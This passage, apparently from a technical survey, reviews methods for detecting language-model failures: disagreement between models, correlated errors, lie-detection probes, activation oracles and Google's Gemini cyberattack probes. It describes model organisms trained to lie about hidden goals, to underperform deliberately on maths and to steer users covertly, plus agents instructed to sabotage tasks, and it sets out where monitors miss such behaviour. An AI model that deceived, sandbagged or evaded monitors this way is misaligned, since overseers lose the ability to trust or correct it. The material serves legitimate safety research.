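| Second model: surprise at the answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model: whether its own answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Comparing answers beat the base model's semantic entropy on three of the four tests and nearly equalled it on the fourth. Surprise did well on MMLU, where an error is a single wrong choice, but did worse than semantic entropy elsewhere. The gain was largest for some confident errors. On MMLU, OLMo-7B's own uncertainty was no better than guessing at finding its errors (0.50), while Qwen2.5-7B's surprise scored 0.90.

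Gorbett and Jana's data only partly support their conclusion that, on MMLU, a different model of the same size is enough and need not be more capable. Surprise worked about as well on MMLU when the second model was 6 points more accurate as when it was 47 points more accurate. But the second model was never less accurate in any pair, and models of the same size can differ in ability. For example, Qwen2.5-7B got 72% of the MMLU questions right and OLMo-7B got 56%. On TriviaQA, larger differences in accuracy did improve detection.

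Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA, where the two models' accuracies were one point apart. Qwen's surprise at the answers had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute Qwen's poor result to gaps in knowledge that the two models share. That may not be the whole explanation, because Mistral's perplexity on its own answers did even worse, at 0.30. Perplexity may be a poor signal for these answers because, as Gorbett and Jana point out, it can penalise an unusual wording of a correct answer.

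Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared whole answers by meaning, using five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from different companies. Their score is

$$U = 1 - \text{average similarity between the base model's answers and the other models' answers}.$$

The measure is the sum of two parts: how much the base model's answers differ from one another, and how much more they differ from the other models' answers. If the base model wrongly answers "Chicago" every time, only the second part can reveal the error. Even among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than right ones did.

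To keep computation comparable, the combined score used two answers from each of five models, and the self-agreement score used ten answers from one. The combined score raised the AUROC by an average of 0.15 across the models on HotpotQA and 0.13 on German–English translation. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

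The practical benefit can be smaller than these figures suggest. If the models withhold the 20% of HotpotQA answers with the highest uncertainty, accuracy on the rest is 69.2% with the combined score and 66.2% with self-agreement alone. On TruthfulQA, the combined score reduced accuracy from 75% to 73%. Disagreement is a poor sign of error when many answers are acceptable, as with summaries, because two good summaries can differ as much as a good one and a bad one. Another language model, Llama-3-70B, judged which answers were correct, so an error that it shared would have counted as a correct answer.

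### Mistakes that models share

A hypothetical example shows how many of a base model's errors a monitor can detect by checking where a second model disagrees. Suppose the base model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. The second model also gets 10 of those 20 wrong, and on 6 of the 10 it gives the same wrong answer. It also gets wrong 10 of the 80 questions that the base model gets right.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong, different answer | Second model wrong, same answer |
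|---|---|---|---|
| Base model wrong (20) | 10 errors exposed | 4 errors exposed | 6 errors missed |
| Base model right (80) | 70 cleared | 10 false alarms | – |

Disagreement exposes at most 14 of the 20 errors. It also raises 10 false alarms, so finding those 14 errors requires checking 24 answers. The AUROC is about 0.79. If the second model had the same overall accuracy but its errors were independent of the base model's, it would get only about 4 of the 20 wrong, and disagreement would expose at least 16.

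*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On the HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%, against 33% for choosing at random among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for those similarities.

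This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two by calculating the share of cases with at least one model error in which both models give the same wrong answer. In the example, at least one model errs on 30 questions, and both give the same wrong answer on 20% of them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also correct for agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance, $c_{\text{exp}}$, from the observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and divide by the most that could remain:

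$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Their version uses the models' probabilities for every option, so different wrong answers count as disagreement. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and $\kappa$ rose with accuracy.

They then had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

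In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.56, and two judges were both wrong 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The correlation barely changed after accounting for how difficult each pair of responses was for smaller models. When there are only two options, judges who are both wrong always agree, so checking for disagreement misses every joint error.

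Errors by smaller open-weight models were much less correlated with those of frontier models, at only 0.07, but that doesn't make the smaller models better monitors, because a monitor also needs to be accurate. Suppose a frontier judge makes 1,000 choices and errs on 80. Given the reported accuracies and correlations, a second frontier judge would disagree with about 32 of those errors and raise about 32 false alarms. A typical small judge, right about 66% of the time, would disagree with about 44 of the errors but raise around 300 false alarms.

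Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests rough numerical estimates, where the errors of different models have a correlation of 0.59. The number of independent estimates worth as much as $n$ correlated ones is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

so 30 estimates from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones. Thirty estimates from a single model, with a correlation of 0.91, are worth about 1.1. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

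### Documents and the cause of an error

Checking an answer against a document can remove this dependence on what models have learned. Usually, a system searches for relevant text and gives it to a checking model, which judges whether the text supports the answer. The checker only has to read and compare, but the search has to find a document that is relevant, correct and up to date.

Whether documents are worth the trouble depends on why the model was wrong. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, distinguish four causes:

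- *Missing knowledge*: the model has no clear preference between the right answer and a wrong one.
- *Wrong knowledge*: the model has learned a falsehood and repeats it consistently.
- *Wrong selection*: the model has the right fact, but something in the prompt triggers a competing association.
- *Unstable inference*: the model can answer correctly, but its answer changes from one attempt to the next.

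In their example of wrong selection, the question is which of two musicians, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, but the model picks Clapton, possibly because it associates him more strongly with the record label.

To assign a cause to each error, Tong and colleagues tested separately whether the model had the required knowledge. For the factual questions, they measured the probability the model gave to the right answer without the original context. They classified an error as wrong knowledge if that probability was below 25%, and as missing knowledge if it was between 25% and 75%. If it was above 75%, they asked the original question six more times. Five or six wrong answers meant wrong selection, and two to four meant unstable inference. They used different tests of knowledge for mathematics and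 for DROP, a set of questions about passages, so the shares of errors assigned to each cause are not strictly comparable across benchmarks.

For wrong selection, they built a detector that finds the phrase with the most influence on the answer, removes it, and measures how the model's preferences change. Removing a misleading phrase often reveals the right fact when the answer was wrong, while removal usually leaves the model undecided when the answer was right. A classifier learns to recognise the difference from labelled answers. The detector mostly extracts more information from the frozen model, but it also needs an alternative answer for comparison. ScientistQA, a set of questions about scientists, includes one, but for mathematics and DROP a language model had to generate it.

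The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Where the researchers tested several methods of one type, it gives the best result. The first row covers the ScientistQA questions for which the model had separately shown that it knew the facts.

| Benchmark | Most common causes of error | Phrase removal | Activations | Consistency of answers | MiniCheck (evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts known | Wrong selection 57%, unstable 26% | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.93 with profiles |
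| ScientistQA, all | Missing knowledge 43%, wrong selection 35% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 with profiles |
| TriviaQA | Wrong knowledge 48%, missing knowledge 37% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | Wrong selection 47%, missing knowledge 21% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| DROP | Wrong selection 57%, missing knowledge 24% | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

MiniCheck, which judges whether a text supports a claim, received full profiles of the scientists after the model had answered. None of the other detectors had these profiles, and MiniCheck had them only on this benchmark. Its score of 0.99 therefore shows how well a checker can do when it is given a document that settles whether the answer is correct. A monitor that has to search for the document will do worse whenever the search fails.

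In the two ScientistQA rows, phrase removal comes within 0.02 of the checker with the profiles when the model knows the facts, but the gap is 0.19 over all the questions. This is what one would expect if the frozen model can help expose its own wrong selections but needs the document for facts it never learned.

The TriviaQA results fit the theory less well. Tong and colleagues expect outside evidence to best detect wrong knowledge and phrase removal to best detect wrong selection. Only 11% of the TriviaQA errors were wrong selections, but phrase removal scored higher there than on any other benchmark and beat MiniCheck. The phrase-removal detector may have learned other signs of error, since it also uses ordinary activations and labelled answers. The main table gives each detector one score per benchmark, so it cannot show which causes of error the detector caught. Testing that directly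 would require a separate AUROC for each cause, calculated against the same correct answers.

### Running code, checking proofs and observing outcomes

Some failures can be detected only by running or measuring something. If a model writes a program that calls a function missing from the installed version of a library, running the program exposes the error, whether or not any model encodes that the function is missing. A small program can check that every step of a mathematical proof in a formal language follows from the rules. Comparing a forecast with the outcome, such as tomorrow's temperature, can show whether the forecast was right.

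Each method checks only what its designer specified. Suppose a model translates a billing program into another programming language and changes how the program rounds half a cent. If every test uses whole cents, the translation passes. Likewise, a proof checker can accept a valid proof of a theorem that someone stated incorrectly in the formal language.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that used language models to translate code between systems and had accepted a wrong translation that caused no visible failure. The engineers found the error after they tried a second model to save money and the two models' code behaved differently on one unit of the program. A single case gives no detection rate, but it illustrates how the methods can work together. Engineers can use disagreement to decide where to look, then use a stronger test to determine which program, if either, is wrong,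 since two programs can differ and both be acceptable.

In the billing example, an engineer could run both translations on thousands of invoices and look for any where the totals differ. This would expose the rounding error if only one model had made it. If both had, the engineer would have to compare the translations with the original program.

Observed outcomes are independent of what models have learned, but they arrive late. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation would be expected even if the models shared no bias. If two forecasters both say 50% because neither can know the outcome, and the event happens, both are too low by the same amount. Asking a third model won't remove this uncertainty. A monitor that waits for the outcome can only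 help correct later forecasts, as in weather forecasting.

### Whether the monitor is just a better model

In some of the experiments, a monitor with its own knowledge is closer to a better model answering the same question than to a monitor of the frozen model. In one of Gorbett and Jana's pairs, the base model solved 37% of the GSM8K problems and the second model solved 90%. If the second model has to solve every problem anyway, someone who wants correct answers should use its solutions and drop the base model. Keeping the base model makes sense only if checking its answers takes much less compute than generating new ones, or if someone needs its output for another reason.

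Checking an answer is easier than producing it when the answer contains something the checker can test. Multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm that they are factors of 8,633 is quicker than finding them. Comparing a quotation with its source is easier than remembering it, and running a program on a test case is usually easier than writing the program. Goel and colleagues note that oversight by models has shown promise on tasks where solutions are easier to check than to produce, though they suspect that similarity between models could still affect the results.

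The checker has no such shortcut for a birthplace, because nothing in the answer "Chicago" shows that it is wrong. Without a document, the checker needs nearly the same knowledge it would need to answer the question itself. Even a written solution may not help a weak checker. On GSM8K, the checker's surprise at the base model's working gave an AUROC of only 0.62 and its direct verdict gave 0.60, while solving the problem again and comparing the answers gave 0.90. The checker gave its verdicts in a single pass without written reasoning, so a model that worked through the solution before judging it might do better.

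A monitor does not always have to be more accurate than the model it checks, though. In the example with 100 questions, both models get 20 wrong, so replacing one with the other would not reduce the number of errors. But if a person checks the 24 questions on which the models disagree and always finds the right answer, only 6 errors remain. The improvement depends on the models making different errors and on the person's knowledge.

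A better model wouldn't replace a document or a measurement either. A larger model trained last month still wouldn't know that the pharmacy now closes at six. The operator could give the frozen model the pharmacy's website before it answers, which would be better than detecting the mistake afterwards. But a model can misuse a document it has been given. Tong and colleagues' wrong selections on TriviaQA were cases where the model strongly favoured the right answer without the retrieved context but answered wrongly with it. A check after the answer can therefore be worthwhile even when the model and the monitor have the same document.

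An operator who uses such a monitor can say that something checks the model's answers. This is a weaker claim than saying that the model's internal signals reveal its failures, because these monitors need only the frozen model's output. The operator also has to state what information the monitor has. In the example, the operator could say that a second model checks all 100 answers, but this check provides no protection against the 6 errors that both models make.

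## Tests on models with planted lies and hidden goals

Two models can make the same mistake because neither has the right information. A model that lies does have it, so its activations may reveal a failure that comparing its answer with a second model's would miss. Testing a lie detector requires confirmed lies, but ordinary use provides few because most false statements are mistakes. Researchers also lack examples of the case that worries them most, a highly capable model that lies to protect a hidden goal. They therefore build *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. If the planted flaw really is a lie, the model encodes the failure by design, and a probe could detect it.

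### When a false statement is a lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, explains what a lie detector needs using the example of a model trained to answer "green" when asked what colour the sky is. The model is lying if it still represents the sky as blue while it answers. But training may instead have changed its belief, or taught it to produce "green" after that question as a reflex, with no internal sign that the answer is false.

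Related questions can expose a changed belief. A model that now believes the sky is green should also choose green paint for a picture of a clear day. A model that answers "green" by reflex is harder to distinguish from a lying model, because it may choose blue paint, as a lying model would. It still believes the sky is blue, but that belief plays no part in its answer. Some researchers call this lying because the model holds the belief in some context. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the belief is present when the model makes the statement, because otherwise a detector would have nothing to find.

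*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* takes its approach to reflexes from animal research. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to go out, then play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on what the opponent is likely to think. One could test the model that answers "green" by varying the listener and the stakes. A reflex would probably persist even if the listener were looking at the sky, and might disappear if the question were reworded. A strategic lie should depend more on whether anyone could be fooled.

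Researchers can prompt a model to lie instead of training it to, but they still can't be sure that it is lying. The model may treat the instruction as a role to play, and the paper argues that it is unclear whether such role-play counts as strategic deception. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere.

A detector can also score well on a test without detecting deceit. If a model answers trivia questions correctly under one instruction and falsely under another, a monitor that can tell which answers are correct can separate the two sets. It would flag an honest mistake just as readily. To rule this out, a test needs honest mistakes among its negative cases, or the same statement made as a lie by one model and honestly by another.

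Errors in answer keys also make these tests less reliable. Cooney and colleagues had a model check an existing benchmark of lies told under pressure, and its answers differed from the official ones in 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. The checking model makes mistakes too, but some of the samples marked as lies are probably mislabeled because the official answer is wrong.

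Verifying that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies that some method can already expose. Those lies may be easier to detect than others.

### Four detectors and thirteen organisms

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. For three families, the original researchers had checked only the models' behaviour. Many of the organisms were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably. Without any special training, it falsely confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

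The researchers therefore trained their own organisms from those two Qwen models, which have 27 billion parameters each. They tried to train seven hidden behaviours into each model and excluded one of the 14 combinations because it did not lie consistently enough, which left 13 organisms. One kind assumes that the user is a woman and denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths problems wrong in English but not in other languages.

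To make each model organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and how to deny it, then collected the base model's responses under that prompt. Another model lightly edited the responses, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model on them with the system prompt removed. The resulting model might, for example, write in its reasoning that it knows the user is female, then deny knowing this in its visible answer. The researchers kept only lies where the reasoning showed the hidden belief.

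The reasoning was part of the training text, so the models could have learned to recite it too. Cooney and colleagues checked this with tasks unlike those in training, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms built on the older Qwen model used the planted gender in 60% of these tasks, and those built on the newer one did so in 78%. On 94% of new problems, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. The beliefs evidently affect more than the trained denials, although the models could still produce a denial automatically, without drawing on the beliefs.

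Before turning to the organisms, the researchers tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models that were told to lie. The models had 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and the questions were trivia that each model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general capability index.

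One detector, the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, judged the transcript, including the reasoning. It scored 0.95 or more on most of the stronger reasoning models, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.52 on Gemma 2 9B, which write no separate reasoning. The judge must have been able to answer many of the trivia questions correctly, so being able to identify a wrong answer was evidently not enough for it to label that answer a lie.

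The table gives median results for the other three detectors. The Did-You-Lie probe was new. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed the Apollo probe, and Pacchiardi and colleagues designed the questions classifier.

| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy, prompted / trained lies | AUROC, prompted / trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the statement | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
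| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations at the model's yes or no when asked whether it lied | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.62 |

The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained model organisms. This score overstates how well it detects lies, because the researchers had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, and the judge read that reasoning.

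The Apollo probe's performance fell less than its balanced accuracy suggests. The researchers set each cutoff so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary responses from a standard set. A detector that catches 5% of the organisms' lies and wrongly flags 1% of their honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52. But an AUROC of 0.75 means that lies still tended to score higher than honest answers. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best cutoff would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Finding that cutoff would take labelled lies from similar organisms, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal would not have.

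Fine-tuning explains only part of the drop. As a control, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender system prompt without fine-tuning it. The Apollo probe and the questions classifier scored near chance on these prompted denials, at 0.50 and 0.51, so they seem to generalize poorly to this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so its decline after fine-tuning is the best evidence that training a lie into a model makes the lie harder to detect, though the control covers only one behaviour in one model.

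Cooney and colleagues also corrected a result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, and the paper described a cutoff that 1% of ordinary responses would exceed. The released code instead set the cutoff at the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled from all responses. With the cutoff as described, detection on the paper's role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The AUROC would have been the same in both versions because it does not depend on the cutoff.

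### Larger probes on the same organisms

Hollinsworth and colleagues later used much more training data and larger probes. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Nearly all its lies contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so labeling them doesn't require a theory of what a particular model believes. In a typical example, an assistant answers a question deceptively, the user asks whether the answer was accurate, and the assistant replies that it was. The largest probe, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and from all the tokens in the last exchange.

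The study's best-known result comes from a sabotage test, in which the researchers instructed agents to pursue a hidden side task, such as sending money to an unauthorized account, while working for a user. After each action they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared each probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". On the largest models, most probes separated the steps after the sabotage began from all other steps with an AUROC above 0.90. The best reached 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

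The probes had an advantage in this test because an agent's activations can reflect the secret instruction in its system prompt, which the researchers hid from the text monitors. For the largest Qwen agent, the test contains 11,021 steps from honest runs, 5,875 from before the sabotage began and 4,807 from after it. By the kind of floor calculation Garg recommends, a detector that recognized only whether the prompt contained a side task would score about 0.83. The probes do considerably better, so they must also detect when the agent turns to the side task. But the prompt planted this lie, so the result provides little evidence about a goal stored only in the weights.

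In the hidden-goal tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of the Institute's organisms. They asked each one about its own goal and about goals it didn't have, so some denials were lies and others were honest. They removed the reasoning before reading the activations. The axial probe's AUROC was 0.90 to 0.94 on four organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that assume a gender, and 0.63 on the maths organism.

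An eighth organism, which the team trained themselves, gives cleaner evidence. When the system prompt marks the user as a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional supplier called Bird Labs and denies having this goal. When the prompt marks the user as a free customer, the model has no such goal, and the same denial is true. Using a cutoff with a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free customers. The weights and the subject of the questions were the same, so neither can explain the difference. An auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would get almost no warning.

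Across the eight organisms, the probe's median detection rate was 40% at 2% false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 denials were lies, a detector with those rates would catch 40 of them and raise 198 false alarms. A much simpler method, asking each organism whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes", caught 39% and had the same median AUROC as the probe, 0.91. Most of what the probe could detect about these lies was therefore also available in the model's output probabilities, even though the model's visible answer was a denial.

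The maths organism shows why a missed lie is hard to interpret. A separate reader of activations also did badly, catching 18 of 282 lies, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when nothing in the conversation concerns maths. When they first had it get a maths problem wrong in the same conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but the wrong answer is also in the text, so anyone who can do the maths has evidence against the model's denial of the goal. And if every missed lie is counted as a missing belief, no result could show that the detector failed.

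### Why the results differ

The two studies of the Institute's organisms conflict less than their main figures suggest.

| Study | What the model did | How the researchers labelled it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooney and colleagues | Lied about trivia when told to | It knew the answer under a neutral prompt | Balanced accuracy 0.81–0.85 |
| Cooney and colleagues | Denied a trained behaviour | Its reasoning stated the belief | Balanced accuracy 0.50–0.65, AUROC 0.62–0.75 |
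| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Denied a trained behaviour | Its reasoning stated the belief, but the probe did not see it | AUROC 0.63–0.94 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Sabotaged a task when told to | A judge assessed its actions | AUROC up to 0.987 |

Hollinsworth and colleagues also made a direct comparison on the seven organisms, where the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 against honest answers, while the Did-You-Lie probe had scored 0.75. Simple probes trained on the new data, each reading one of the four deeper layers, scored between 0.74 and 0.86, so the larger design accounts for about half the improvement or more. But the two evaluations used different questions, and the Institute's figure also includes the organisms built on the older Qwen model.

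In this comparison, the text given to the axial probe included the organism's reasoning as well as its denial. If the reasoning states that the user is female and the answer denies knowing the user's gender, the answer contradicts earlier text, and FIBS trains probes to detect such contradictions. The axial probe averaged 0.95 on the gender organisms with the reasoning present. In the main test, which removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, it scored 0.81 and 0.83.

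Training data can also determine which kinds of deception a probe detects. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied linear probes on Gemma 2 9B. They paired each factual statement with an instruction to be honest and, separately, with an instruction to be deceptive, then trained the probes to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They stopped reading activations five tokens before the statement ended so that a probe couldn't simply learn whether the statement was true. Across 2,000 such probes, the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer and the choice of training facts each explained less than 3%.

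On ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, a probe with the standard instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe the researchers could choose in advance reached 0.721. The mean rose to 0.797 only when they picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results, which favours probes that scored well by chance. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained with instructions about giving in to pressure scored 0.697.

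Probes trained on part of each set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. This suggests that the low scores come from poor transfer between kinds of deception, although a probe trained on one set can also learn that set's incidental features. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organizations should decide which kind of deception concerns them and train a probe for it. The more varied training instructions did not reliably improve results when Cooney and colleagues tried them on their 31 models. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains on some models and large losses on others.

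The FIBS results are consistent with that conclusion. One probe trained on a great deal of data detected several kinds of lie, but its performance ranged from nearly perfect to poor across the organisms. In the sabotage test, the amount of data mattered more than its variety. With 39,000 training transcripts, going from 14 to 28 sources changed the mean AUROC by at most 0.005.

### Hidden words that a trained reader misses

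A detector can also fail because of its training, even when the information is easy to find. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) shows this with activation oracles, which are verbalizers trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

One experiment used versions of Qwen3-8B trained to play a guessing game. Each version has a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and may give hints but must not reveal it. The experiment compared an oracle trained on activations from the original model with oracles trained on activations from the versions with secret words. In the clearest condition, the oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same word did so only 35% of the time.

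The failure was specific to the word. When given a model with both secrets, an oracle trained on the "leaf" model assigned "leaf" a low probability but could still find "moon". Linear probes could recover the missing word from the oracle's activations far more often than chance. Removing the effects of training from a group of the oracle's middle layers made it more likely to name the word. So the oracle had the information, but its training kept it from reporting the word. The oracle plausibly learned to ignore the secret because it was present in every training example and never helped answer a question.

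Linear probes on the game-playing models themselves identified the secret word almost perfectly. However, the researchers trained and tested the probes on the same fine-tuned models, which weakens this evidence because a probe could succeed by telling the models apart, without detecting the secret word itself. A second method, which converts the change in activations into a ranking of words, found the secret word when models gave hints but often had trouble when they refused or talked about something else. The experiments also cover only one small model and five words.

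Even so, they give auditors another reason not to conclude that a model lacks information just because a verbalizer fails to report it. The same problem might affect other detectors trained on the model under investigation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate probe on each organism's activations. On the two gender organisms, an oracle trained only on the original model did much better than these probes, scoring 0.99 and 0.98. But the oracle also read every layer and the whole conversation, so the difference may not be due to blind spots.

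### From planted flaws to unplanned ones

Model organisms can more easily show that a detector is unreliable than that it is reliable. If a probe misses many planted lies, an auditor can't rely on it to rule out hidden goals, but even a probe that catches them all may miss lies that developed in another way. Cooney and colleagues made their organisms by turning a system prompt into training data, so the result may resemble prompted behaviour more than a goal that emerged during ordinary training. They also put no pressure on the organisms to evade the detectors. A model whose training had penalized detectable lies could be much harder to catch, and Cooney and colleagues consider training organisms against detectors an important next step.

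How much this matters depends on how the detector is used. An auditor who treats a flag as a reason to investigate can benefit from a detector that catches 40% of lies, or even one that detects general misbehaviour instead of lying. Cooney and colleagues call this the *weak hope* for lie detectors. Their *strong hope* is that a detector could support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a certain goal". They consider the strong hope far out of reach, and the FIBS results do not change that, because the probes missed so many lies.

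Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a flaw that no researcher had planted. Models developed in China sometimes repeat official positions when asked about politically sensitive subjects. A language model rated the answers to 90 such questions, and the researchers kept only the answers rated almost certainly deceptive or almost certainly truthful. On every model except the smallest, all four probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98.

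This is encouraging, because the behaviour came from the developers' own training and the probes had seen no examples of it. But the labels depend on the judge's view of the facts, and a model trained on official accounts may believe some of them. The same model sometimes answered truthfully, which is some evidence of a contrary belief but doesn't establish what the model represented when it answered falsely. Excluding 81% to 92% of each model's answers also made the task easier. The truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so a probe could do well partly by responding to the subject of the question. A stronger test would compare truthful and false answers to the same question, and check the model's belief with neutral questions that depend on the same fact.

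## Records of monitors in use

A monitor on a deployed system encounters failures that nobody planted, among far more ordinary traffic than any test set contains. Nobody labels the failures it misses. Developers have begun to publish accounts of such monitors, but they describe the monitors' design in more detail than their error rates.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google uses activation probes on its language model Gemini to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the underlying research, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe reads the activations at one middle layer while the model processes a prompt, and a score above a threshold can stop the model from answering as usual. The task is hard because a request to attack a server can closely resemble a request to defend one.

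The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. Both sets contained attacks and harmless prompts that were hard to tell from attacks. They left long prompts out of the training data because training on them took over ten times the resources for similar results. The test data included long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and attacks produced by automated testing.

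Probes trained this way often failed on long prompts. In a probe that averages a score over all tokens, for example, harmless text can outweigh a short attack. Suppose each token of a harmful passage scores 4, every other token scores −1, and an average above 0 triggers the alarm. A 50-token attack in a 100-token prompt gives an average of 1.5. The same attack in a 10,000-token prompt gives about −0.98, so the alarm doesn't trigger. Taking the highest score instead solves this problem, but then one stray token can cause a false alarm. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages the scores within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. With equal weights, a single stray token scoring 4 would give −0.5, while ten harmful tokens in a row would give 4.

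The best probes classified prompts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either alone, although the error bars are wide. The combined system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the remaining prompts, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The error rate is a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting most, so it doesn't give the share of attacks that get through.

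Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that known jailbreaks also succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method the team tried. An attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless is never passed to the language model for checking, so the language model cannot correct the probe's mistake.

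A reader can usually tell from the prompt alone whether it asks for an attack, so a language model that reads only the text does about as well as the probe. The probe's main advantage is that it needs little extra computation, because Gemini has already done most of the work. The Gemini probes are therefore good evidence that activations contain usable information, but not that a monitor can detect what the model fails to encode.

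### The same probe on different servers

Apart from rounding differences, the input determines a model's activations. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the last digits of the sum. That order can depend on the batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The same prompt may therefore produce slightly different activations when the server is busy.

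In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews or recognized spam, and Khatri compared each probe's verdicts across three batch sizes and three number formats. When the probes read only the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed.

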